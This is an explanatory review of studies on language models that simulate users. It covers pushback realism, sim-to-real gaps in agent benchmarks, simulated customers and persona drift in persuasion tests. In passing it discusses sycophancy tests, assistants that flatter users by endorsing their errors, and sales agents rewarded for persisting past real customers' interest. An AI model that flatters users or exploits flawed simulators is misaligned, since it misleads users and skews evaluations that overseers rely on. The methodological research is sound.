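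A negative D means the simulator's pushback depends less on the assistant's stance than people's does. The 95% confidence interval is −0.17 to −0.08. D measures only effect fidelity, because a constant error in level cancels out. Luna falls short on both kinds of fidelity, because its pushback is 12.8 points too high on average and doesn't change with the assistant's stance.

These figures leave out people who never answered. When Huang counted silence as no pushback in a random subset of 300 conversations, D was −0.17. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, whereas Luna more often declined to reply after an endorsement.

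Luna's replies did change in other ways after a challenge. In 21.2% of them, Luna wrote that the assistant had misread the request, often with a phrase like "I meant". Only 5.7% of real users did this. Huang labels such replies *repair* rather than pushback, but someone who writes "I meant" may simply be insisting. Claude read 40 of these replies for Huang. It classed 19 as reinterpreting the request, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned, and another 19 as insisting on the request in different words. If a share f of all repairs are really pushback, the stance gap becomes

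D = 0.148f − 0.122

where 0.148 is how much more Luna's repairs increase after a challenge than people's do. For f between 0.3 and 0.5, D lies between −0.08 and −0.05. If every repair counts as pushback, D is +0.03, which is not significantly different from zero. The true gap is therefore probably about half the headline figure.

### Disagreement or error?

Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right. A judge model rated the correctness of the assistant's position in each case. When the assistant endorsed the user's position, "incorrect" means it agreed with a mistake.

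| Assistant's reply | Judge's rating | Real users' pushback | Luna's pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users' pushback rose by about 12 points when the assistant disagreed with them, whether the assistant was right or wrong. It rose by only about 5 points when the assistant's position was incorrect. Luna's pushback rose much more in response to an incorrect position, by 28 points when the assistant disagreed with the user and 42 when it agreed.

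The 58.1% is the strangest figure in the table because the assistant has just agreed with the view Luna is supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing that user, objected that the argument fails because the infinite time comes from the choice of coordinates. Claude read 20 conversations of this kind. Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten of them, while no real user did.

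Huang didn't plan this analysis in advance, and the result for real users depends on which judge rates correctness. When Claude Opus 5.5 rated it in about 150 challenges, Luna's pattern was the same (25% against 50%), but real users also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong (27% against 14%). So real users may care more about correctness than the table suggests.

### The curse of knowledge

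In 1989, the economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber described a *curse of knowledge*, in which people find it hard to ignore what they know when predicting what less informed people will do. Huang suggests that something similar happens to Luna, which reacts like an expert checking facts instead of a person with an opinion.

There is good evidence that language models have trouble playing people who know less than they do. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) asked six models to take Norwegian reading tests as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would. The prompt mentioned that the pupil might make mistakes. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered 96% to 99% correctly. More capable models tended to be further off. Random guessing matched the pupils' spread of scores more closely than any of the models did.

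Balog and Bakken had more success when they limited the model's memory. The model extracts a few statements from the text and must then answer from those alone. This narrowed the gap considerably for several models, whereas telling them to act like a child hardly restrained them.

In 360 conversations, Huang instructed Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The effect of correctness fell from 41 points to 31, though Huang's target was to halve it. The effect of stance rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points among real users in that sample. The curse of knowledge does not seem to be the whole explanation, even though both effects moved in the direction it would imply. If it were, pushback against both kinds of incorrect reply should have fallen. Pushback against endorsements of incorrect positions did fall, from 56.6% to 41.3%, but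 pushback against incorrect challenges hardly moved, from 53.7% to 52.0%.

The instruction worked for endorsements but not for challenges. The reading tests showed that an instruction can't make a model forget what it knows, but that doesn't explain this difference. Luna may simply have followed the part about reacting to agreement. It also declined to reply more often, in 13.1% of cases instead of 3.5%. Some of the "incorrect" challenges were unwarranted objections or refusals, and a user needs no special knowledge to object to those. Huang measured neither what the users knew nor what the simulators knew, so the curse of knowledge is only a plausible explanation for part of the pattern.

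The other attempted fix was to show Luna, before each of 398 conversations, three messages that real users had sent after a similar challenge or endorsement. Luna's pushback fell to about 24%, somewhat closer to the human level, but was still almost the same after challenges (24.0%) as after endorsements (23.5%). Showing it three randomly chosen replies instead worked about as well.

### Other simulators came closer

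Huang ran four more simulators, three of them on only about 195 conversations each. The last column is the simulator's average pushback minus people's.

| Simulator | Real users, challenge / endorsement | Simulator, challenge / endorsement | D | Excess pushback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% / 8.2% | 27.1% / 27.1% | −0.12 | +12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% / 7.9% | 33.8% / 25.6% | −0.04 | +15.9 |
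| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% / 9.4% | 50.0% / 33.0% | +0.05 | +26.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 43.4% / 23.6% | +0.08 | +18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 13.5% / 7.1% | −0.05 | −5.0 |

Sonnet and Opus push back more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, and the increase in percentage points is about the same as for real users. But both models push back far too often overall, so their increase is smaller than real users' when measured as a ratio. Real users pushed back more than twice as often after a challenge as after an endorsement, while Sonnet pushed back only one and a half times as often. Sonnet and Opus were significantly more sensitive to stance than Luna on the same conversations, but the difference was not significant when repairs were counted as pushback. The sample is too small to distinguish Haiku from either Luna or real people.

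A simulator can also check facts while responding to disagreement. Sol pushed back against 62% of incorrect challenges and 26% of correct ones, and Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong.

Huang's study is a preprint by a single author, and all its real conversations come from one collection. The study did not randomise the assistant's stance. The challenges and endorsements came from different search procedures and differ in topic, period and position in the conversation. In the largest batch from a single procedure, D was −0.08, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. The search also favoured clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of real users pushed back, so the 20.5% figure does not represent everyday disagreement.

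Language models assigned all the labels, and the main judge comes from the same family as Luna. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, D was again negative on 100 conversations, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was +0.02. The exact size of D is quite uncertain. Comparisons between simulators are somewhat more reliable because they use the same conversations and judge.

### Too polite and too helpful

Luna's excess pushback is unusual, since other studies mostly find simulated users too agreeable. The task may explain the difference. Luna had claims to check, while most other studies give the simulated user an errand, such as returning a purchase.

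τ-bench is a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained a polite word such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15% of people's. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers often gave all their details at the start, while people tended to wait for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent, and GPT-4o was more likely to suggest another approach politely. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

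Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these cover behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people at each level of difficulty, and the sixth whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. For each behaviour, the score compares the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

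100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models reliably scored higher only within OpenAI's GPT series. Among Anthropic's models, for example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and much weaker Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

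The behavioural scores compare averages over whole conversations, so a simulated customer who complains as often as people do but at the wrong moments could still score well. Even the score for reactions to errors counts angry words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The human customers were also playing a role, and may have been more patient than people whose air purifier had really broken.

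Zhou and colleagues also prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages became less common, but so did emotional ones, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

An agent's measured success rate can depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The study also compared simulated customers with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of people. Part of that difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth. A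 simulator can also be a much worse substitute for some people than for others. Averaged over all levels of difficulty, simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the range of behaviour in real and simulated users instead of averages. They gave 24 simulators the goals of real users from 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 types. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 means no difference) to measure how differently real and simulated users were spread over these types. Two sets of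 real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing, and the one that did best on writing had WildChat conversations in its training data.

On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected solutions and asked for alternatives about as often as people did. It rarely reproduced curt, commanding users, and it added thanks, greetings and goodbyes that real users seldom wrote. Larger models were not consistently closer to people. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 slightly reduced the divergence from real users on coding, from 0.246 to 0.226. Many of the simulators were far more like each other than like real users, so agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either behaves as people do.

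A simulated user can score higher on overall realism by never objecting. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. They then applied three published sets of quality measures, each of which detected only five or six of the faults. The combined scores were higher for simulated users instructed to approve broken work than for unaltered ones.

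### Customers who don't buy

Participants in the τ-bench studies were assigned a goal, so they had little reason to lose interest in it, whereas real customers can lose interest at any time. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment.

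A Claude model read each of 374 real conversations up to a given point and wrote the customer's next message, doing this at up to three points per conversation. A judge model then sorted each real and simulated message into one of five stages, from resisting to deciding to buy. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages showed deliberation, such as asking about the price, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked how much the service cost.

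Chen's main measure numbers the stages from 0 to 4 and compares the simulator's error for buyers and non-buyers. Simulated non-buyers were 0.40 stages too close to a purchase, while simulated buyers were only 0.09 stages too close. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure would count errors against even a perfect simulator. If two customers have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to write "busy" and leave while the other is about to ask the price and later pay, the simulator has no information to tell them apart. It would be too keen for the first customer and too reluctant for the second.

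The two groups together give clearer evidence. A perfect simulator's errors would roughly cancel out across the two groups, but the simulated buyers also resisted slightly less than the real ones and deliberated more (46.6% compared with 33.7%). Across the whole sample, about 20% of real users' messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of simulated users' messages.

Chen also told the simulator that it could be curt, uninterested or impatient. The average error fell from +0.24 to −0.04 stages, but non-buyers were still 0.10 stages too close to a purchase and buyers were now 0.19 too far from one. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. But a simulator that has the right average and can't predict who will leave should produce the same pattern, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks.

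Comparing responses to sales tactics avoids this problem because it doesn't involve sorting customers by what they did later. After a neutral question from the agent, 3.5% of real customers' messages and 4.7% of simulated ones showed deliberation. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. The agent chose when to pitch, so the difference between pitches and questions isn't purely an effect of pitching. But the real and simulated customers were answering the same pitches, and the simulated ones showed deliberation much more often.

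Like Huang's, this study has one author and uses labels from language models. It covers a single service and tests less than its title suggests. Every comparison starts at a point where the real customer wrote another message, so the study can't show how often a simulated customer would have left without replying.

### Consequences for tests of sycophancy and persuasion

A typical sycophancy test checks whether an assistant abandons a correct answer because the user objects. If the simulated user objects only when the assistant is wrong, the assistant should give way, and the test instead measures whether it accepts valid corrections. A test of how the assistant responds to social pressure needs a simulated user who sometimes objects without a good reason, as real people do.

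Luna is slightly less extreme. It disputed 21% of the correct challenges, about as many as real users did. But it disputed incorrect ones more than twice as often, so a test that counts every concession as sycophancy would penalise an assistant for many correct concessions. Developers can reduce this problem by using questions with known answers and scoring only the cases in which the assistant was right. The problem is also smaller in tests that specify exactly when the simulated user should object, instead of leaving that to the simulator.

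When an assistant endorsed a mistaken claim, only 12% of real users pushed back, but Luna did so 58% of the time. Simulation would therefore understate the harm done by an assistant that flatters people by endorsing their errors, because real users would rarely resist it.

In a persuasion test, simulated customers like Chen's would make pressure look more effective than it is. A developer who trained a sales agent on them would reward it for continuing to pitch after real customers would have lost interest.

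## How do simulated people drift, and when does drift look like belief change?

A persuasion test needs a simulated person to remain the same person throughout, and language models can fail at this in two ways. In *persona drift*, the simulated person departs from the assigned persona as the conversation grows longer. In *drift between conditions*, the model simulates a different person depending on which message it receives, so the groups being compared no longer match. Either kind of drift can change a belief score without any persuasion.

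### How a persona fades

A simulated patient with depression may turn cheerful after a single reply from the therapist, and a simulated school pupil may suddenly reason like a postgraduate (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*).

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured how fast this can happen. Recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend, who asked short, interested questions and never argued. After every four messages, four language models rated each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54. In the 200 conversations without a reminder of the persona, the average score fell from 27.5 after four messages to 7.6 after 28.

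Part of this fall may be natural. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a real student who has already described a chaotic morning may well change the subject. Leins and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison. But the friend never tried to change the student, so the result shows that a simulated person can change a lot without any persuasion.

### Proposed causes

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites two findings of drift from 2024. Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to a copy of itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated debaters tended to drift towards the model's own bias, whichever side they had to represent.

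A common explanation for drift is that the model gives less attention to the persona as the conversation grows. The persona prompt comes first, and for each new word the model divides a fixed total of attention among all the text so far. A 200-word persona makes up two thirds of the text after 100 words of conversation, but only about 6% after 3,000. Attention doesn't follow word counts exactly, so the persona's share of attention may differ from these figures.

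A result in *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) fits this explanation. Merrill and Srivastava simulated long public meetings with models that imitated real participants, such as judges and school board members. They trained a classifier to recognise each speaker, then measured the share of simulated lines it attributed to the intended speaker. Between the first and last tenth of a meeting, this share changed by less than 0.1 in nearly all of their set-ups. The models only ever saw the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting (roughly 750 words), so a long history couldn't weaken the persona's influence. They didn't test longer histories, though. The models without special training were also poor imitations from the start, so their share had little room to fall.

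Training is another likely cause. Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which makes them poorly suited to playing a stubborn sceptic. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, suggest that models also get little training in the user's role. A model playing a client may therefore return to the assistant's role and start giving advice.

The model's own views may also influence the simulated person's stance. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and each model rated its own stance from 1 to 5 after every turn. When two copies of the same model talked without assigned sides, their ratings settled at a level that depended on the model. Grok 4.1's ratings stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku's stayed below the midpoint. Ko and Geiping call this an *attractor*, a pattern that a model's conversations settle into whatever the topic.

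They then assigned opposite sides to two different models. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards the middle from either side, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned that way without an assigned side, so this is weak evidence that it can hold a view that isn't its own. The drift Taubenfeld and colleagues described therefore doesn't happen in every model. Where it does seem to happen, these debates can't distinguish a pull towards the model's own view from a tendency to agree with its partner.

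The partner also matters in other ways. Ko and Geiping compared the last message a model sent to a copy of itself with the last one it sent to a different model. On average, GPT-4.1 nano had moved about 67% of the way towards the other model's usual ending, and Claude Haiku only 27%. These distances reflect the whole text, including its style, so they don't measure belief. But they suggest that a simulated target may drift differently with different persuaders. A ranking of persuaders could then partly reflect whose style the target picks up most easily.

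Some drift comes from the software that connects the two models. Chat models receive a conversation with labels that mark each message as the user's or the assistant's. If both models get the same labelled transcript, one of them sees its own messages under the other speaker's label. Luo and Laban compared this set-up with one in which each model sees its own messages labelled as its own. Human annotators looked for *echoing*, in which a speaker takes over the partner's role or point of view. Across nine pairings of three models, they found it in 9% to 82% of conversations with shared labels and in none with corrected labels. Correcting the labels reduced other kinds of drift but didn't eliminate them. A simulated sceptic who echoes the persuader will look persuaded, so anyone running such a test should rule out this fault first.

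### Measuring persona drift

Abdulhai and colleagues define three measures, each ranging from 0 to 1. All three use a judge model, J, which compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't.

*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of the simulated person's lines that fit the persona prompt. For a prompt P and lines r₁ to r_T, it is

(1 / T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

*Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict no earlier line:

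(1 / (T − 1)) × Σₜ₌₂ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

The minimum means that a single contradiction with any earlier line is enough to make a line count as inconsistent.

*Question-and-answer consistency* uses a list of questions about the persona, such as whether the person enjoys crowds. After each line, a model infers the answers from the conversation so far. The score is the share of these answers that match those the persona prompt implies.

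Suppose a persona prompt describes a woman who opposes closing city centres to cars. She argues against the closure in her first six lines and for it in her last four. Six of her ten lines match the prompt, so her prompt-to-line consistency is 0.6. Five of the nine lines after the first contradict no earlier line, so her line-to-line consistency is 5/9, or 0.56. If she had supported the closure from the first line, her prompt-to-line consistency would be 0 and her line-to-line consistency would be 1, because every line would contradict the prompt but none would contradict an earlier line.

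Abdulhai and colleagues found something close to this in one of the small, older models they tested. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B had a line-to-line consistency of 0.99 but a prompt-to-line consistency of 0.62. It hardly ever contradicted itself, yet more than a third of its lines didn't fit the persona, so a smooth conversation is no evidence of a stable persona. The judge that produced these scores agreed with human raters between 50% and 94% of the time, depending on the task and the measure.

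Luo and Laban put their questions to the simulated person instead. Before the conversation and at intervals during it, they ask what values guide this person's decisions, how the person copes with stress, and what motivates them. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so asking it can't influence what follows. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, e, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Drift at turn t is one minus the cosine similarity between the first answer and the current one:

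Driftₜ = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

A value of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction. The measure shows that an answer has changed but not which way, and a change of wording or subject can also raise it.

Direct questions can also miss drift. Leins and colleagues report from earlier studies that models often still describe their persona correctly when asked, even after it has faded from what they say in conversation. In a persuasion test, a simulated person might then answer the questionnaire as a firm sceptic while already agreeing with the persuader in the conversation. Scoring only the questionnaire could give a very different result from scoring only the conversation.

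### When drift counts as persuasion

None of these measures can distinguish drift from persuasion. The woman in the example has a prompt-to-line consistency of 0.6 whether she drifted from her persona or was persuaded by a good argument, and a persuasion test counts her as persuaded in both cases.

A control conversation about something else can show how far she would have moved anyway. Moore and colleagues used such conversations with people, and the same design works for simulated targets. Here is an invented result:

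| Topic of conversation | Belief before | Belief after | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing city centres to cars, with a persuader | 20 | 44 | +24 |
| Dogs and cats | 20 | 35 | +15 |

The simulated sceptic moved by 15 points in a conversation that didn't mention cars. If drift works the same way in both conversations, what the persuader wrote explains at most 9 of the 24 points.

Those 9 points may still include drift. If a persona fades as a conversation gets longer, it fades in both conversations, so the control accounts for that. But nobody argues for the closure in the control, so the control can't reveal a tendency to agree with whoever argues for it. A *naive persuader*, which only restates the claim without arguing for it, would reveal more of that tendency.

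The pull of the model's own view is easier to spot if the persuader argues each side in turn. Suppose the target moves +8 points when the persuader argues for the closure and −2 when it argues against. The average, +3, is movement towards the closure whichever side the persuader argues. The remaining 5 points in each case are movement towards the persuader's side. This assumes the arguments for both sides are equally strong, which is hard to guarantee.

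### Reminding the model of its persona

The simplest remedy is to repeat the persona during the conversation. Leins and colleagues tested five ways of doing this, running 200 conversations for each. They gave the reminder either at fixed points (after 8, 16 and 24 messages) or whenever the symptom score had moved by about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each reminder stayed in the model's context for only the next reply.

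| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

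For the instruction in the last row, a monitor model received the ratings of all 18 symptoms and wrote a few sentences telling the student how to show the faded ones again. This worked far better than the other reminders, but 87% overstates how complete it was, because the percentages cover only the decline after the eighth message, when the first reminder could take effect. By then, the conversations without reminders had lost about 8 of the 20 points they would lose in total. Even with specific instructions, the score fell by nearly 8 points.

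Giving reminders only after drift appeared worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. Most of the reminders' benefit seems to have worn off quickly. With the short reminder at fixed points, the score fell by about half a point over stretches with a reminder and by almost 5 points over stretches without one, although the second figure includes the steep early decline.

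The success of the specific instructions is partly built into the design, because the monitor worked from the same 18 items that the judges scored. Consistent behaviour also doesn't show that the student was realistic ("stability is not validity", as Leins and colleagues write), because the monitor's target was the student's behaviour in the first four messages, which may already have been unrealistic.

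In a persuasion test, reminders can also reverse the change being measured, because the complete persona normally includes the person's opinion. If a good argument has just changed the mind of the woman in the example, a reminder that she opposes the closure will tend to change it back. A monitor would be worse, because it would detect any shift in belief and instruct her to undo it. Researchers could avoid this by leaving the belief they are measuring out of the reminders and including only traits that the argument shouldn't alter, such as the woman's job, her manner and how readily she trusts strangers.

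### Training for consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues changed the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. The simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, played patients, students and ordinary conversation partners, and earned a reward for each line that the judge rated consistent with the persona prompt.

Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students, and it stayed high in longer conversations. The study's headline figure, a cut of over 55%, is for inconsistency, so it can't be compared directly with these gains. For example, a rise in consistency from 0.80 to 0.96 is a 20% gain, but it cuts inconsistency by 80%.

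This reward treats a change of mind as an error. If a good argument convinces the simulated woman after her sixth line, every later line in which she supports the closure earns nothing, so the training rewards her for never giving in, whatever the argument. The simulated students are the clearest example. In earlier work, a teacher model could easily talk a student into a learning style that was easier to teach. Abdulhai and colleagues treat this as a fault to remove, which makes sense for training a tutor, but in a persuasion test it is the behaviour the researcher wants to measure.

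Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of view, but their main results cover consistency and don't measure how well the trained simulators still respond to arguments. Researchers could test this by reusing the control conversation. In the invented example, the sceptic moved by 24 points with the persuader and by 15 in the control, a difference of 9. If training removes only drift, the sceptic should afterwards move by about 9 points with the persuader and 0 in the control. If the shifts are 1 and 0, training has removed most of the response to the argument along with the drift. A consistency score would rise in both cases, so researchers couldn't use it to distinguish them.

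### When the message changes the reader

Reminders and training address drift over a conversation, but a simulated person can be the wrong person as soon as the first message arrives. In an experiment with people, random assignment gives each message about the same mix of readers. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from Google DeepMind, shows why it is misleading to think a simulation improves on this by giving both messages to an identical persona.

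A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" specifies almost nothing about him, and the model fills in the rest from all the text it has, including the message being tested. In Lin and colleagues' example, two simulated men with this same persona each talk to a different health coach. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model has the man reply like a serious athlete. The other coach speaks in general terms, so the model writes a less active man. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

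The same point in symbols starts with the traits that the persona states, L, and the person's full set of traits, X. A is the message (0 or 1) and Y is the response, such as a belief shift. For real people, the average response to message a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

The last factor is the mix of people who have the stated traits. It doesn't depend on the message, because people have their traits before they read anything. A language model works from the text it has so far, which contains the persona and then the message. It infers the unstated traits from both, so its average response is

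E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

The model learned from text in which people's traits affect what they read and hear. Athletes, for example, have more technical conversations about exercise, so technical language is a clue that the listener is an athlete. As a result, P(X | A = 1, L) differs from P(X | A = 0, L), and the two messages are tested on different groups of simulated people.

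Suppose that each of two messages shifts open-minded people by 12 points and everyone else by 2, so the messages are equally persuasive. But one of them sounds like something an open-minded person would read, and the model therefore simulates more open-minded readers for it.

| | Open-minded readers | Average belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Message 0 | 50% | 0.50 × 12 + 0.50 × 2 = 7.0 |
| Message 1 | 65% | 0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 2 = 8.5 |

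Message 1 appears 1.5 points more persuasive, although the messages do not differ. In this simple case, the error is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in how far the two groups move, or 0.15 × 10. Adding more simulated readers makes the false effect more statistically significant but does not make it smaller.

Lin and colleagues derive the error for the general case, in which the messages may also differ in their real effect. Let μ(a, b) be the average response to message a among the people whom message b implies. The simulation reports μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0). The true effect compares both messages on the same people, averaged over the two groups:

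True effect = ½ [μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 1)] + ½ [μ(1, 0) − μ(0, 0)]

Subtracting this from the reported effect leaves the bias:

Bias = ½ [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + ½ [μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

Each bracketed term in the bias holds the message constant and changes only the people. In the example, μ(1, 1) and μ(0, 1) are both 8.5, while μ(1, 0) and μ(0, 0) are both 7. The true effect is therefore 0 and the bias is 1.5.

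The bias can also hide a real effect. If message 1 moves everyone by an extra 1.5 points but makes only 35% of its simulated readers open-minded, the average shift is 0.35 × 13.5 + 0.65 × 3.5 = 7.0. This is the same as for message 0, so the two messages appear equally effective.

Control conversations have this weakness too. A chat about dogs and cats may lead the model to simulate a different person than a debate about traffic policy would, even if both start from the same persona. Subtracting the belief shift in the control chat from the shift in the debate removes persona drift only if the model ends up simulating similar people in both.

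### Negative controls

Researchers can't observe a simulated person's unstated traits, but they can ask about some of them. A *negative control* is a question whose answer the message cannot affect in a real person, such as whether they are a citizen. If simulated readers of one message say they are citizens more often than readers of the other, the choice of message has changed who is being simulated. A useful negative control must also be related to the traits that could affect the belief being studied. No argument could change a real person's blood type, but asking about it would reveal little about whether the simulated readers' politics had changed.

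Lin and colleagues summarise the difference between two sets of answers with the *total variation distance* (TVD). For each possible answer z, it takes the gap between the two shares, adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

TVD = ½ × Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. With invented figures for party membership, it works like this:

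| | Republican | Democrat | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After message 0 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| After message 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |

The TVD is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0), or 0.20. One simulated person in five would have to change party to make the two groups match.

A TVD above zero doesn't prove drift, because chance also makes two samples differ. Lin and colleagues ran most personas 30 times with each message, but ran Gemini 3 Flash only five times per persona and message. If half of the answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes" after either message, the average TVD from chance alone is about 0.10 between two batches of 30 answers and about 0.25 between two batches of five. A sensible baseline would be the TVD between two batches of answers given after the same message.

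Lin and colleagues tested six models in two kinds of experiment. In the first, a survey on US politics, simulated people were described only by age and sex. Each read one of two statements: that border security should be a top concern, or that immigrants contribute a great deal and enforcement should matter less than reform. They then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. In the second, a simulated user asked an AI agent to recommend a book or film. The agent discussed one title with a positive or negative bias, and the user rated how likely they were to read or watch it.

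The researchers asked each negative-control question in a separate branch of the conversation, so the answers couldn't influence one another. They asked about citizenship, race, political party and ideology. In the survey, they also asked about other political priorities, such as climate change and terrorism, and in the conversations about books and films, they asked whether the user had already heard of the title.

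The answers differed substantially between conditions in most combinations of model and experiment. Some of these questions are less than ideal, though, because the message could also change a real person's answers. A statement about border security might change how important a person considers terrorism, and perhaps even how conservative they call themselves. It is much less likely to change what they say about their race or citizenship, but for some models the answers to the demographic questions hardly changed in the book experiment even while the measured effect was still changing. The questions least likely to be affected by the message may therefore also be the least able to detect drift.

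A stronger model might be more prone to this problem because it is better at inferring what kind of person a message implies. Lin and colleagues point out that two of the smaller and older models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little in the film experiment. But Gemma-3-4B had an especially large TVD in the survey, so the evidence is mixed.

Negative controls also work within a single conversation, if researchers ask the same question before and after it. Doudkin and colleagues' question about single-use plastic served as such a control more or less by accident, and only the simulated people changed their answers to it.

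### Adding traits to the persona

If the model fills gaps in the persona differently after each message, the obvious repair is to leave fewer gaps. Lin and colleagues do this in steps:

1. They run the experiment with the short persona and measure the TVD of the negative controls.
2. If it is too high, they ask the simulated person about further traits after each message.
3. For each persona, they pool the answers from both conditions, draw one set at random and add it to the persona.
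4. They start again from the beginning, with the longer persona reading both messages, and repeat until the TVD is low enough.

In the earlier example, 50% of readers are open-minded after one message and 65% after the other. Drawing equally from both conditions gives 57.5%. Once the personas specify who is open-minded, both messages should reach the same people, and the false effect disappears because the average shift is 0.575 × 12 + 0.425 × 2 = 7.75 points for each. This assumes that the model follows the added trait, which isn't certain, because describing a trait in a prompt only approximates selecting people who have it.

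In the survey, the TVD fell as the personas gained traits. In the book and film experiments, it fell clearly for some models and hardly changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The measured effects of the messages changed over the first few rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that drift had biased the original estimates, since adding traits shouldn't matter much if the groups already match. That seems reasonable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong if every round misses the same trait.

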